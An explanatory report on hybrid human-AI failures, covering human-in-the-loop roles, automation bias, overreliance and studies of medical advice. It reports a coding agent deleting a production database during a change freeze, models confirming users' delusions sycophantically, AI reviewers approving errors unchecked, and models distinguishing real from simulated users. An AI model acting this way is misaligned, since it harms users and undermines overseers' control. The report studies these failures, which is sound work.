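# AI failures that need a person to occur: how they arise and how to classify them

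## The ways a person can be part of an AI system

Most AI systems work alongside people, who may read the output before it is used, pick from a set of suggestions, or type the next message in a conversation. Engineers and lawmakers often include a person as a safeguard and call this a human in the loop, meaning someone who checks, approves, corrects or decides as part of the system's operation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. But a person's presence also makes hybrid failures possible, meaning failures that need both a person and an AI system to occur.

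Suppose a firm buys an AI program to process its suppliers' invoices. When it runs by itself, the program holds any invoice that closely resembles an earlier one. The clerk who previously did the job looked up a supplier's past invoices before paying a new one. The firm now has the clerk review the program's output. Because the clerk will see every invoice, the firm sets the program to forward doubtful ones with the recommendation "pay" and a confidence score instead of holding them. The clerk knows that the program compares every invoice with the records, and so stops looking up past invoices. A supplier accidentally sends the same invoice twice, and the firm pays it twice.

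The double payment is neither a pure machine fault nor an ordinary human error. If the program reads 1,900 as 7,900 on a blurry scan, that is a machine fault, because an engineer could feed in the same scan without the clerk and get the same wrong number. If the clerk miscopies an account number while paying a bill by hand, that is ordinary human error, because it could happen without the program. In the double payment, one could fairly call the clerk careless or the program badly configured, but either a careful clerk or a well-configured program would have been enough to stop the second payment.

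The failure in the invoice case needs a person in order to occur, while other failures involve a person by definition. Overreliance, for example, means that a person accepts a system's output or action when it is wrong.

### What the person is there to do

A person can have roughly three roles in an AI system. An overseer watches the system work and is supposed to step in if it goes wrong, but can miss an error. A user of advice makes a decision after seeing the system's recommendation, like a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, and can accept bad advice or reject good advice. A conversation partner exchanges messages with a chatbot, often with no decision to make, and the outcome that matters may be what the person comes to believe. A conversation partner can also help cause the error, because the chatbot bases its replies partly on what the person types.

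Two incidents show how much the person's position matters. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a journalist who spent two hours in February 2023 trying to steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot back to ordinary search while it produced declarations of love. The journalist could have closed the window at any time. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself) deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out only after it was gone.

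Wang and colleagues collected 695 such incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both where a person was involved in each of the system's contributions and where the system took the lead. They conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how much the system does between points of human involvement, which is decided by whoever deploys it. So the same model on the same task could fail in different ways in different set-ups. That seems right, but the evidence is indirect, because the incidents involve many different products and nobody compared one model on one task under two set-ups. The reports also seldom included details such as which actions needed approval, so the researchers could only sort autonomy into "low" and "high".

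These roles can overlap, and with agents they usually do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several separate traditions. In aviation, the person's role was to prevent harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, it was to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, it was to give feedback that a model could learn from. Someone using an AI agent may be doing all three while also trying to finish a task. The agent keeps stopping to request permission, and the user who wants the result is also the only person checking whether the next step is safe. After many such requests, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss as approval fatigue.

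### How much the person's answers can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by what the person in them can do, which the word "overseer" doesn't specify. It illustrates the classification with a program that plans a driver's route.

In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only let the system proceed or stop it. The driver enters a start and a destination, the planner displays one route, and the driver can take it or ignore it. In an *endpoint action*, a single human decision settles the output after the system has finished its computation. The planner offers several routes, perhaps labelled "fastest" and "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. In an *involved interaction*, the person and the system take turns, and each answer the person gives affects what the system asks next. The driver might begin with "I want to visit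 my sibling". The planner asks when, does some computation, asks what the driver needs to bring, and computes again. It may eventually recommend a train, or a different day closer to the sibling's birthday.

The formal version comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can and cannot compute. An oracle machine is an algorithm, call it *T*, that can pause at certain points, put a question to an outside source of answers (the oracle), and carry on with whatever comes back. Here the person is the oracle. The person's answers amount to some function *f* that the developer can neither see nor control, and Chiodo and colleagues do not assume that the answers are correct or even consistent from one day to the next. A question counts as a *real query* if the computation can branch at that point and the branches do not all lead to the same set of possible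 outputs. The person can also halt the machine with an emergency stop, but stopping does not count as an output. The three arrangements then come out as follows:

- In trivial monitoring the machine makes no real queries. *T* computes the same function whoever is watching, and the person can only prevent it from finishing.
- In an endpoint action the machine makes exactly one real query, then halts and outputs the answer. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
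- In an involved interaction the machine makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed beforehand. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

Under this definition, whether a question is a real query depends on the whole computation. For example, a machine might be trying to guess a whole number *n*, which is the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. If it first asks whether *m* is even, that question is not a real query, because *n* could still be any whole number. If it then asks whether *k* is even, that question is real, because the two answers together determine whether *n* is even. Without the first question, the second would not be real either. Nobody can therefore establish that a person's answer matters just by seeing a question on one screen.

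The classification describes what a person's answers could change, but not whether the person has the time or patience to give good ones. For example, a planner that asks a fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions could, computationally, replace them with one choice at the end from a list of 2^20 options, a little over a million. Chiodo and colleagues raise this case and note that people can answer 20 questions far more easily than they can read such a list.

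An arrangement can also shift from one type to another in use. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, produced scores that other people used in their decisions, which was nominally a weak form of endpoint action. The courts treated it as automated decision-making, which Chiodo and colleagues equate with trivial monitoring. They think the shift is partly explained by automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of searching and judging for oneself.

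Even with a genuine endpoint action, the outcome can depend heavily on one step. In the following two cases, the machine detected what it was meant to detect, and the failure came afterwards. At the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, an AI scanner flagged two men for a manual check that was supposed to be definitive. Nobody passed a metal-detecting wand over them, and they carried firearms into the stadium. In the Notre-Dame fire of 2019, which involved a much simpler alarm system, the monitoring office received the message "fire" with no exact location. A guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

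Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where it is feasible. They take the person as a given and argue that a designer should ask what a machine can accomplish with that person's help. A machine that may ask many times can solve more problems than one that may ask once, and each question exposes an intermediate step of a computation that would otherwise be opaque. This argument concerns what is possible and leaves open how often a tired or credulous person will answer badly. Chiodo and colleagues accept that fatigue and bias can build up over many exchanges, which is partly why they pair the three arrangements with a separate list of failure categories. An open-ended conversation with a chatbot is also an involved interaction, the arrangement in which a person's contributions, including mistakes, have the most influence.

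### Where the idea comes from

Control rooms had these problems decades before chatbots did. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of chemical plants, power stations and cockpits tended to regard human operators as unreliable and tried to replace them with automation. The operators were left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which were mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

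Automation makes people worse at taking over in an emergency. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a novice in an emergency, when the plant is behaving strangely and the job requires more skill than usual. The expert also lacks current knowledge of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

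Monitoring is hardly easier. Bainbridge argued that operators have no clear basis for judging a computer's decisions if the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". She also suggested that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Mitchell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents, for which they describe the evidence as still emerging.

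Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary in 1997. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped, usually because of frequent false alarms. Designers often set alarms without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of real faults, goes off wrongly in 1% of normal checks, and one check in 10,000 involves a fault. Over a million checks, it will catch 99 of the 100 faults and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly, but will also ignore it when there is a real fault.

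Their fourth term, *abuse*, applies to designers and managers, who may never operate the system themselves. It means that designers automate a function, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for its effect on human performance, so the operator is left with whatever tasks were not automated. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. In the invoice example, the firm decided to forward doubtful invoices marked "pay", which led to the clerk's misuse.

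If the failure can come from how the parts are combined, it makes sense to study the combination. Hollnagel and Woods (1999) proposed this in *Cognitive systems engineering*, a paper first published in 1983. They objected to treating a person and a machine as components that can be analysed separately. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods applied the idea to the expert systems of the day, programs that offered solutions in fields such as medicine. He thought the right question was how well the person and the program performed together, whereas the builders of these systems asked whether the program's answers were usually correct. He also thought the pair should do better than either could alone.

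Woods doubted that the usual design would work. The user collected data for the program and could then, in practice, only accept or reject its answer, while remaining responsible for the result. Woods expected such users either to reject the program's answers habitually or to stop overriding them, and warned that the user and program together might do worse than the program alone. He also cited a suggestion that doctors should be able to enter facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them, so that the doctors would accept its answers. Those unused entries would not be real queries in the later terminology of Chiodo and colleagues.

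There is some dispute about how far to take the joint view. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, sets out a strong version, in which one cannot study people, their tools and their surroundings separately and then combine the results. Taken literally, that would leave little room for machine faults, yet an engineer can reproduce a misread scan without a clerk. A weaker version is enough for hybrid failures, and it can be drawn from models Woods describes, in which an automated monitor raises an alarm and a person then confirms or dismisses it. The monitor and the person are distinct in these models, but the result still depends on how they interact, above all on how readily the monitor raises an alarm and how busy the person is. A monitor that is very sensitive when tested alone can be of little value to the person if it is biased towards one answer. For the same reason, the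 firm could not use separate error rates for the invoice program and the clerk to work out how often the two together will pay a bill twice.

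## How to tell whether a failure needs a person

Because separate error rates reveal little about how the pair performs, the invoice firm would have to measure the pair as well. It could process the same batch of old invoices with the program alone, with the clerk alone, and with the two together. A mistake that appears only, or much more often, when they work together is a hybrid failure.

Suppose the batch contains ten duplicate bills. The program alone holds all ten, the clerk alone catches nine, and the clerk with the program catches three. The firm then pays seven bills twice, although neither the program nor the clerk missed more than one when working alone.

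This classification depends on what "the program alone" means. A tester who ran the program with the new settings and counted the label "pay" as its answer would record ten machine faults. The firm wants to know whether adding the clerk helped, so the fair baseline is the program as it ran before. Someone deciding whether to repair the label would instead use the program with the new settings as the baseline.

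Averages can also hide a hybrid failure. If the clerk and the program together catch more misread amounts but miss more duplicates, the overall error rate may not change. The firm therefore has to compare each kind of error separately. To find out whether the clerk trusted the program too much or too little, it also needs separate measures of reliance.

### Three grades of dependence

Failures can depend on a person to different degrees. The three grades used here were devised for this report.

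Some failures, such as overreliance, need a person by definition. The comparison adds nothing for these, because the rate for the model alone is necessarily zero. But which cases count depends a lot on how the failure is defined. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes a count of overreliance cases among 1,339 reports in the public AI Incident Database. For that count, overreliance meant relying on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. A clerk who approves a correct invoice without reading it has overrelied in that sense, but not in the narrower sense of accepting something wrong.

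Other failures need a person *to occur*. A model may answer correctly when tested alone, while people who consult it still reach wrong answers. This is the grade of failure that the three-way comparison can detect, and a developer who tests only the model will miss it.

A third group of failures needs a person *only to do harm*. Suppose a lawyer asks a model for court decisions that support an argument, and the model makes one up. Anyone can look up the decision and find that it doesn't exist, whether or not the lawyer believed it. The invented decision is therefore a machine fault and not a hybrid failure, although it harms nobody until someone relies on it. This classification is less secure for agents, because an agent with access to the court's filing system could submit the invented decision itself.

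### A randomised study of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the full comparison. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering, and the researchers merged their lists into an answer key.

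The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. In each scenario, they chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. The list of conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the answer key.

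To test the models alone, the researchers gave each one the full text of the scenarios and asked the same two questions. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users but was better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high.

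The exchange failed at two points. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, depending on the model, so they left out some conditions they could have identified from the full scenario. Participants then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions barely better than chance.

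Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

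It is often hard to say whose mistake caused a failure. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only one participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. GPT-4o did not ask the other about this, though a doctor probably would have.

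The study is strong evidence that the failure to name conditions needed a person to occur. Its evidence is weaker for wrong choices about courses of action. The models alone were wrong in over 40% of cases, so many of the users' wrong choices may have begun as model errors. The gap between Llama 3 and its users was also not statistically significant.

The control group worked "alone" but could search the web, so the study compares a chatbot with people's usual sources, not with unaided people. The models tested alone received a complete description written by doctors, which no patient would type, so their 94.9% is the accuracy of a model once someone else has gathered the facts. The study ran between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but thought it unclear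 whether real users would benefit.

A cheaper test without users would have missed most of this. The researchers scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%.

They also tried replacing the participants with a language model. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and then answered the two questions. Over 300 such conversations, the simulated patients scored well above the real people:

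| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Real person using other sources | better than with a model | about the same as with a model |

The simulated patients' scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard. With perfect prediction, if simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people would too, giving a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for courses of action. For naming conditions, they were -0.01, -0.17 and -0.01, which shows no positive relationship. The simulated patients also varied far less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course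 of action either every time or never.

### Tendencies that show only with a partner

The comparison assumes that whatever is in the model will show when the model is alone, but some properties, which philosophers call dispositions, show only under the right conditions. Salt is soluble even if it never leaves a dry jar. For its solubility to show, the conditions must include a partner, in this case water, which must itself be able to dissolve salt.

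Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is a disposition of this kind. A model can't agree with a user who hasn't expressed an opinion, but that seems a poor reason to call sycophancy a hybrid failure, since the developer may have trained it into the model before anyone used it.

A language model should count as running alone if no person takes part while it runs, even if a person wrote the text it responds to beforehand. It always needs some text, just as the invoice program needs a scan. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models this way. A clinician wrote 16 scenarios of 12 messages each, in which a user gradually develops a delusion and begins to act on it. Another model scored the replies from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (agrees with it or elaborates on it). The overall average was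 0.91, and the models' averages ranged from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested that the user seek help.

Confirming a delusion is a machine fault, because an engineer can reproduce the confirming replies with only a text file. A delusional spiral needs a person by definition, because it ends with the user holding the belief firmly. Both can occur in the same conversation.

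Some tendencies, unlike solubility, can change when only something outside the object changes. A key that opens a door can no longer do so once someone changes the lock, even though the key itself is the same. Some descriptions of models are more like this. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's published report on a model), Anthropic (2026) noted that the model sometimes wrote in a dense, terse style, as if the reader shared its context. The engineer who set the task may easily follow a note written this way, while a colleague misunderstands it. A classification of model tendencies can list sycophancy without describing any particular user, but an entry for "writes confusing notes" is incomplete unless it specifies the reader.

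### Whether the partner has to be a person

In the medical study, the models alone scored 94.9% at naming conditions, while the simulated patients scored 60.7%. That accounts for more than half of the total drop, with no real person involved. So part of the failure seems to come from passing a case through a conversation with someone told to sound like a layperson, a role a second AI can play. The rest of the drop appeared only with real people. This division is rough because the simulated patients did badly on different scenarios from the real ones.

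Conversations between two AI models are a purer case. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) described connecting two copies of the model with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to profuse gratitude, and by 30 turns most had turned to spiritual themes, Sanskrit, emoji or empty space. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and had not intentionally trained the model towards it. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which it had a specific task or role, so it did not need a partner that was a copy of itself with no task.

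Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this with a game of Chinese whispers played with AI-generated pictures, which usually ends in grotesque caricature. On this explanation, the model has a slight bias that grows a little with each copy. If every message were 5% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about four times as effusive as the first. Someone reading a single reply would hardly notice a 5% difference.

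The outcome also depends on the partner. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They represented the content and style of each reply as 384 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations ended in a region characteristic of that model, whether or not they assigned sides.

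They then paired different models and measured how far each one moved towards its partner. Let *a* be the point where model A ends up with a copy of itself, *b* the point where model B ends up with a copy of itself, and *m* the point where A ends up when paired with B. The pull on A is

α = (*m* − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) / |*b* − *a*|²

A value of 0 means A made no progress towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means it went the whole way. Claude Haiku averaged 0.266 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665, so Haiku mostly kept its own style while GPT-4.1 nano largely took on its partner's. The models also moved off the line between the two endpoints, typically by about 80% of the distance between those endpoints. Some of that movement may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, knowing how each model behaves with its own copy was not enough to predict how the pair would behave.

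The drift also varies from one model to the next. Anthropic reported in 2026 that 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations with itself ended in the bliss state, and that the state had disappeared entirely from the 4.5 generation onwards. But Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found it in four of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic looked for long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a different opening prompt and a looser criterion, having a model judge whether each conversation had reached a meditative or symbolic phase.

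It is doubtful whether this drift is a failure. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that models gave more safe answers to harmful requests after such conversations, although a conversation about arithmetic had some of the same effect on one model. The drift does show that a conversation can build up a shared theme without a person in it, so if a user and a chatbot drift in a similar way, the user's psychology may not be the whole cause.

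An AI can also take the place of the human reviewer who approves without checking. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models as reviewers on material containing 145 inserted errors. With an ordinary prompt, they caught only a small fraction of the errors. Adding one sentence telling them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the idea of overreliance to a language model, testing whether it trusts another program's assurances too much when looking for security flaws.

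A human reviewer may miss an error because of boredom or hurry, while an AI reviewer may miss it because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. On one leaderboard cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A model can also be worse at checking its own work than at checking others' work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment in which 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own output, though they could correct identical errors when the experimenter presented them as someone else's.

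Shared mistakes limit what a second check can achieve. Suppose a model misjudges 20% of a set of true-or-false claims, and its checker misjudges 10%. Both will be wrong on 2% of the claims if their errors are independent, and on 10% if the checker errs only where the model does. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses these two cases as limits, although the overlap can fall below the first if the two tend to err on different claims. The same arithmetic applies to a clerk and a program. A person may share fewer of a model's mistakes than another model would, which is a reason to keep a person as the checker, but only testing the pair can show whether this is so.

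It helps to add a fourth condition to the comparison, in which a second AI takes the person's place. If the failure disappears, that is some evidence that it needed a person. If it remains, a second party was enough, though the person and the AI may fail for different reasons. The substitute also has to be convincing, because a model that can recognize a simulated user may behave differently with one. Anthropic found that its models' ability to tell real users' messages from imitations was improving faster than their ability to write the imitations.

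### When there is no model-alone version

Many uses of a chatbot can't be reduced to a task the model does alone. Someone who wants to talk through a divorce chooses the subject, supplies the facts and decides when to stop, so without that person there is no conversation to score. A researcher can still randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and give others something else, then compare how they fare. If the chatbot group does worse, the chatbot probably had an effect. But the researcher can't tell from this result whether the model had a fault that its developer could have found by testing it without users, or gave reasonable replies that happened to suit those people badly.

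The person-alone version can be missing too. Someone who cannot program may use a coding agent to build an app that leaks its customers' data. Without the agent, they would have produced no app, so there is no unaided attempt to compare this one with.

A script can stand in for the person, as in the delusion tests, but it doesn't change in response to what the model says. The clinician's tenth message is the same whether the model challenged or encouraged the delusion at the fourth. A real user might have changed their mind by then, or become convinced much sooner. The scores therefore measure how a model treats someone who is already becoming deluded, but not whether the model would have led them into the delusion.

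Real incidents are even harder to classify, because the record shows the system only in interaction with the person. An investigator who has the chat log can resend the user's messages to the model and see whether it repeats its bad replies. But the user wrote those messages in response to the model's original replies, so the model's output partly shaped even the user's half of the log.

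## Why a person with AI advice can do worse than the AI alone

A single decision made with advice is easier to study than an open-ended conversation, because a researcher can record what the AI suggested, what the person chose and which answer was right. Many studies use the judge-advisor framework from older research on advice between people. In these studies, the AI is the "advisor" that makes a recommendation, and the person is the "judge" who decides what to do with it.

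Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and puts the chance of fluid around the lungs at 30%. A program then displays its own estimate, 70%. The radiologist looks again, moves to 40% and, because that is still below half, reports no fluid. One measure of the program's influence is the *weight of advice*, which is how far the person moved as a share of the distance between their first answer and the advice:

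weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

For this radiologist it is (40 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 0.25. Someone who ignored the program would score 0, and someone who adopted its figure would score 1. For yes-or-no answers, researchers can instead count how often people switch to the AI's answer after first giving a different one.

Both measures require a record of the person's first answer. Counting accepted advice does not distinguish people who relied on the AI from people who already agreed with it, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*.

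### The accuracy of the pair

Over many decisions, the result depends on how often the person ends up right when the AI is right, and how often when it is wrong. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *p* the chance that the person ends up right when the AI is right, and *q* the chance that the person ends up right when the AI is wrong. The joint accuracy is then

*J* = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

In an invented example, an AI is right 90% of the time. A person who sees its advice gives the right answer in 85% of those cases and in 40% of the cases where the AI is wrong, so their overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 80.5%. If the person would score 75% alone, the advice has helped them, but they still do worse than the AI would alone.

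In 100 such cases, the person on average changes 13.5 of the AI's right answers to wrong ones and corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes. The pair can beat the AI alone only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil, which is hard when the AI is accurate because there are few mistakes to correct. Even if this person corrected all ten, the pair would be right in only 86.5% of cases, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

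The person could score 90% by accepting everything. Someone who can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones does best by always following it, so a high rate of overreliance is not necessarily foolish, though it makes the person useless as a check. The formula also counts every mistake equally. If the AI's mistakes are missed cancers and the person's are unnecessary follow-up scans, 4 corrections may well be worth 13.5 extra scans.

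### Relying too much and too little

The person in the example both overrelies and underrelies on the AI. They fail to correct 60% of its mistakes, which is overreliance when they accepted the AI's wrong answer, and they replace 15% of its right answers with wrong ones, which is underreliance. Telling them to trust the AI less might reduce the overreliance but worsen the underreliance.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were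 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they got nearly a fifth of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was right. If those rates held for the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced readers rated about 62% of them correctly and the very experienced readers about 71%, while the suggestions were correct for 70%.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a suggestion replace one's own judgement. It can cause overreliance, but either can occur without the other. A doctor may examine a scan carefully, independently make the same mistake as the program, and so accept its wrong answer without any automation bias. A doctor who accepts the program's answer without examining the scan shows automation bias but will still be right whenever the program is. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine.

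Ibrahim and colleagues list overconfidence, discomfort with automation, and distrust after seeing a machine make errors as possible causes of underreliance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes doctors who dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions but accept wrong suggestions that fit what they already believed. Favouring advice that agrees with one's own view could therefore cause both underreliance and overreliance.

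### Worse than the person, or worse than the better of the two

The advice does harm if the person does worse with it than without it. It may still be helping when the pair does worse than the better of the two would alone. That shortfall matters less where the law or ethics requires a person to decide, because the AI alone is not an option.

The invented pair's accuracy of 80.5% is higher than the person's alone but lower than the AI's. If the person kept the same habits but the AI's accuracy were below about 78%, the pair would also do worse than the 75% the person scores alone. With an AI that is right half the time, the pair's accuracy would be 62.5%. Something similar happened with early computer aids for reading electrocardiograms. According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions (2020)*, doctors in a 2003 study read them more accurately with correct advice, but fell far below their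 unaided accuracy when the advice was occasionally wrong.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used AI that was not generative. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23, a small loss.

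The pair's performance depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed the person by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at two different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which fits these results, though they did not test it directly.

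The losses also occurred mainly in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks such as writing or making images, the average gain was 0.19, though this was not clearly different from zero.

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new since the first review. People with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better, the person alone or the AI alone. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The comparison is also slightly biased, because the baseline is whichever of the two scored higher in that experiment, and a lucky score can raise it.

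### Why radiologists did not gain from a better program

These averages show that people often fail to benefit from advice, but not how they use it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists used predictions from CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019. The radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the program's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the program did not receive. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

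The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the program's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. So the radiologists had useful information that the program lacked, which is the usual argument for keeping a person involved, but they failed to combine it well with the program's predictions. The predictions helped when the program was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out in the average.

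To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner, using odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. In simplified form, their model is

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from own view)

The evidence term is the logarithm of how many times more likely the program's prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists had estimated values of *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the program's evidence about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would. Suppose a radiologist starts at 30% and the program provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by four. An ideal reasoner would end at 63%, while a radiologist with the estimated weights would end at about 40% and might well not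 act on that estimate.

The second error was that radiologists treated the program's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This error can explain the harm, whereas giving good evidence too little weight would only make the improvement smaller. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition and the program gives a particular patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that prediction raises the probability of the condition. But a radiologist who has noticed a suspicious shadow has already taken it into account, and if the program analyzed the same shadow and gave only 30%, that may be a reason to worry less. When the program's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while the ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

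The radiologists therefore relied too little on the program overall, and were still misled by it in particular cases. But the pattern varied between individuals, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the program. The study measured accuracy as agreement with experts, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

### Doctors advised by language models

A language model can give reasons as well as a number, which might help doctors use its advice better. In an early trial in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to work with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest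 improvement in decisions about patient care. Members of the public in the study by Bean and colleagues also did worse than the chatbots they consulted.

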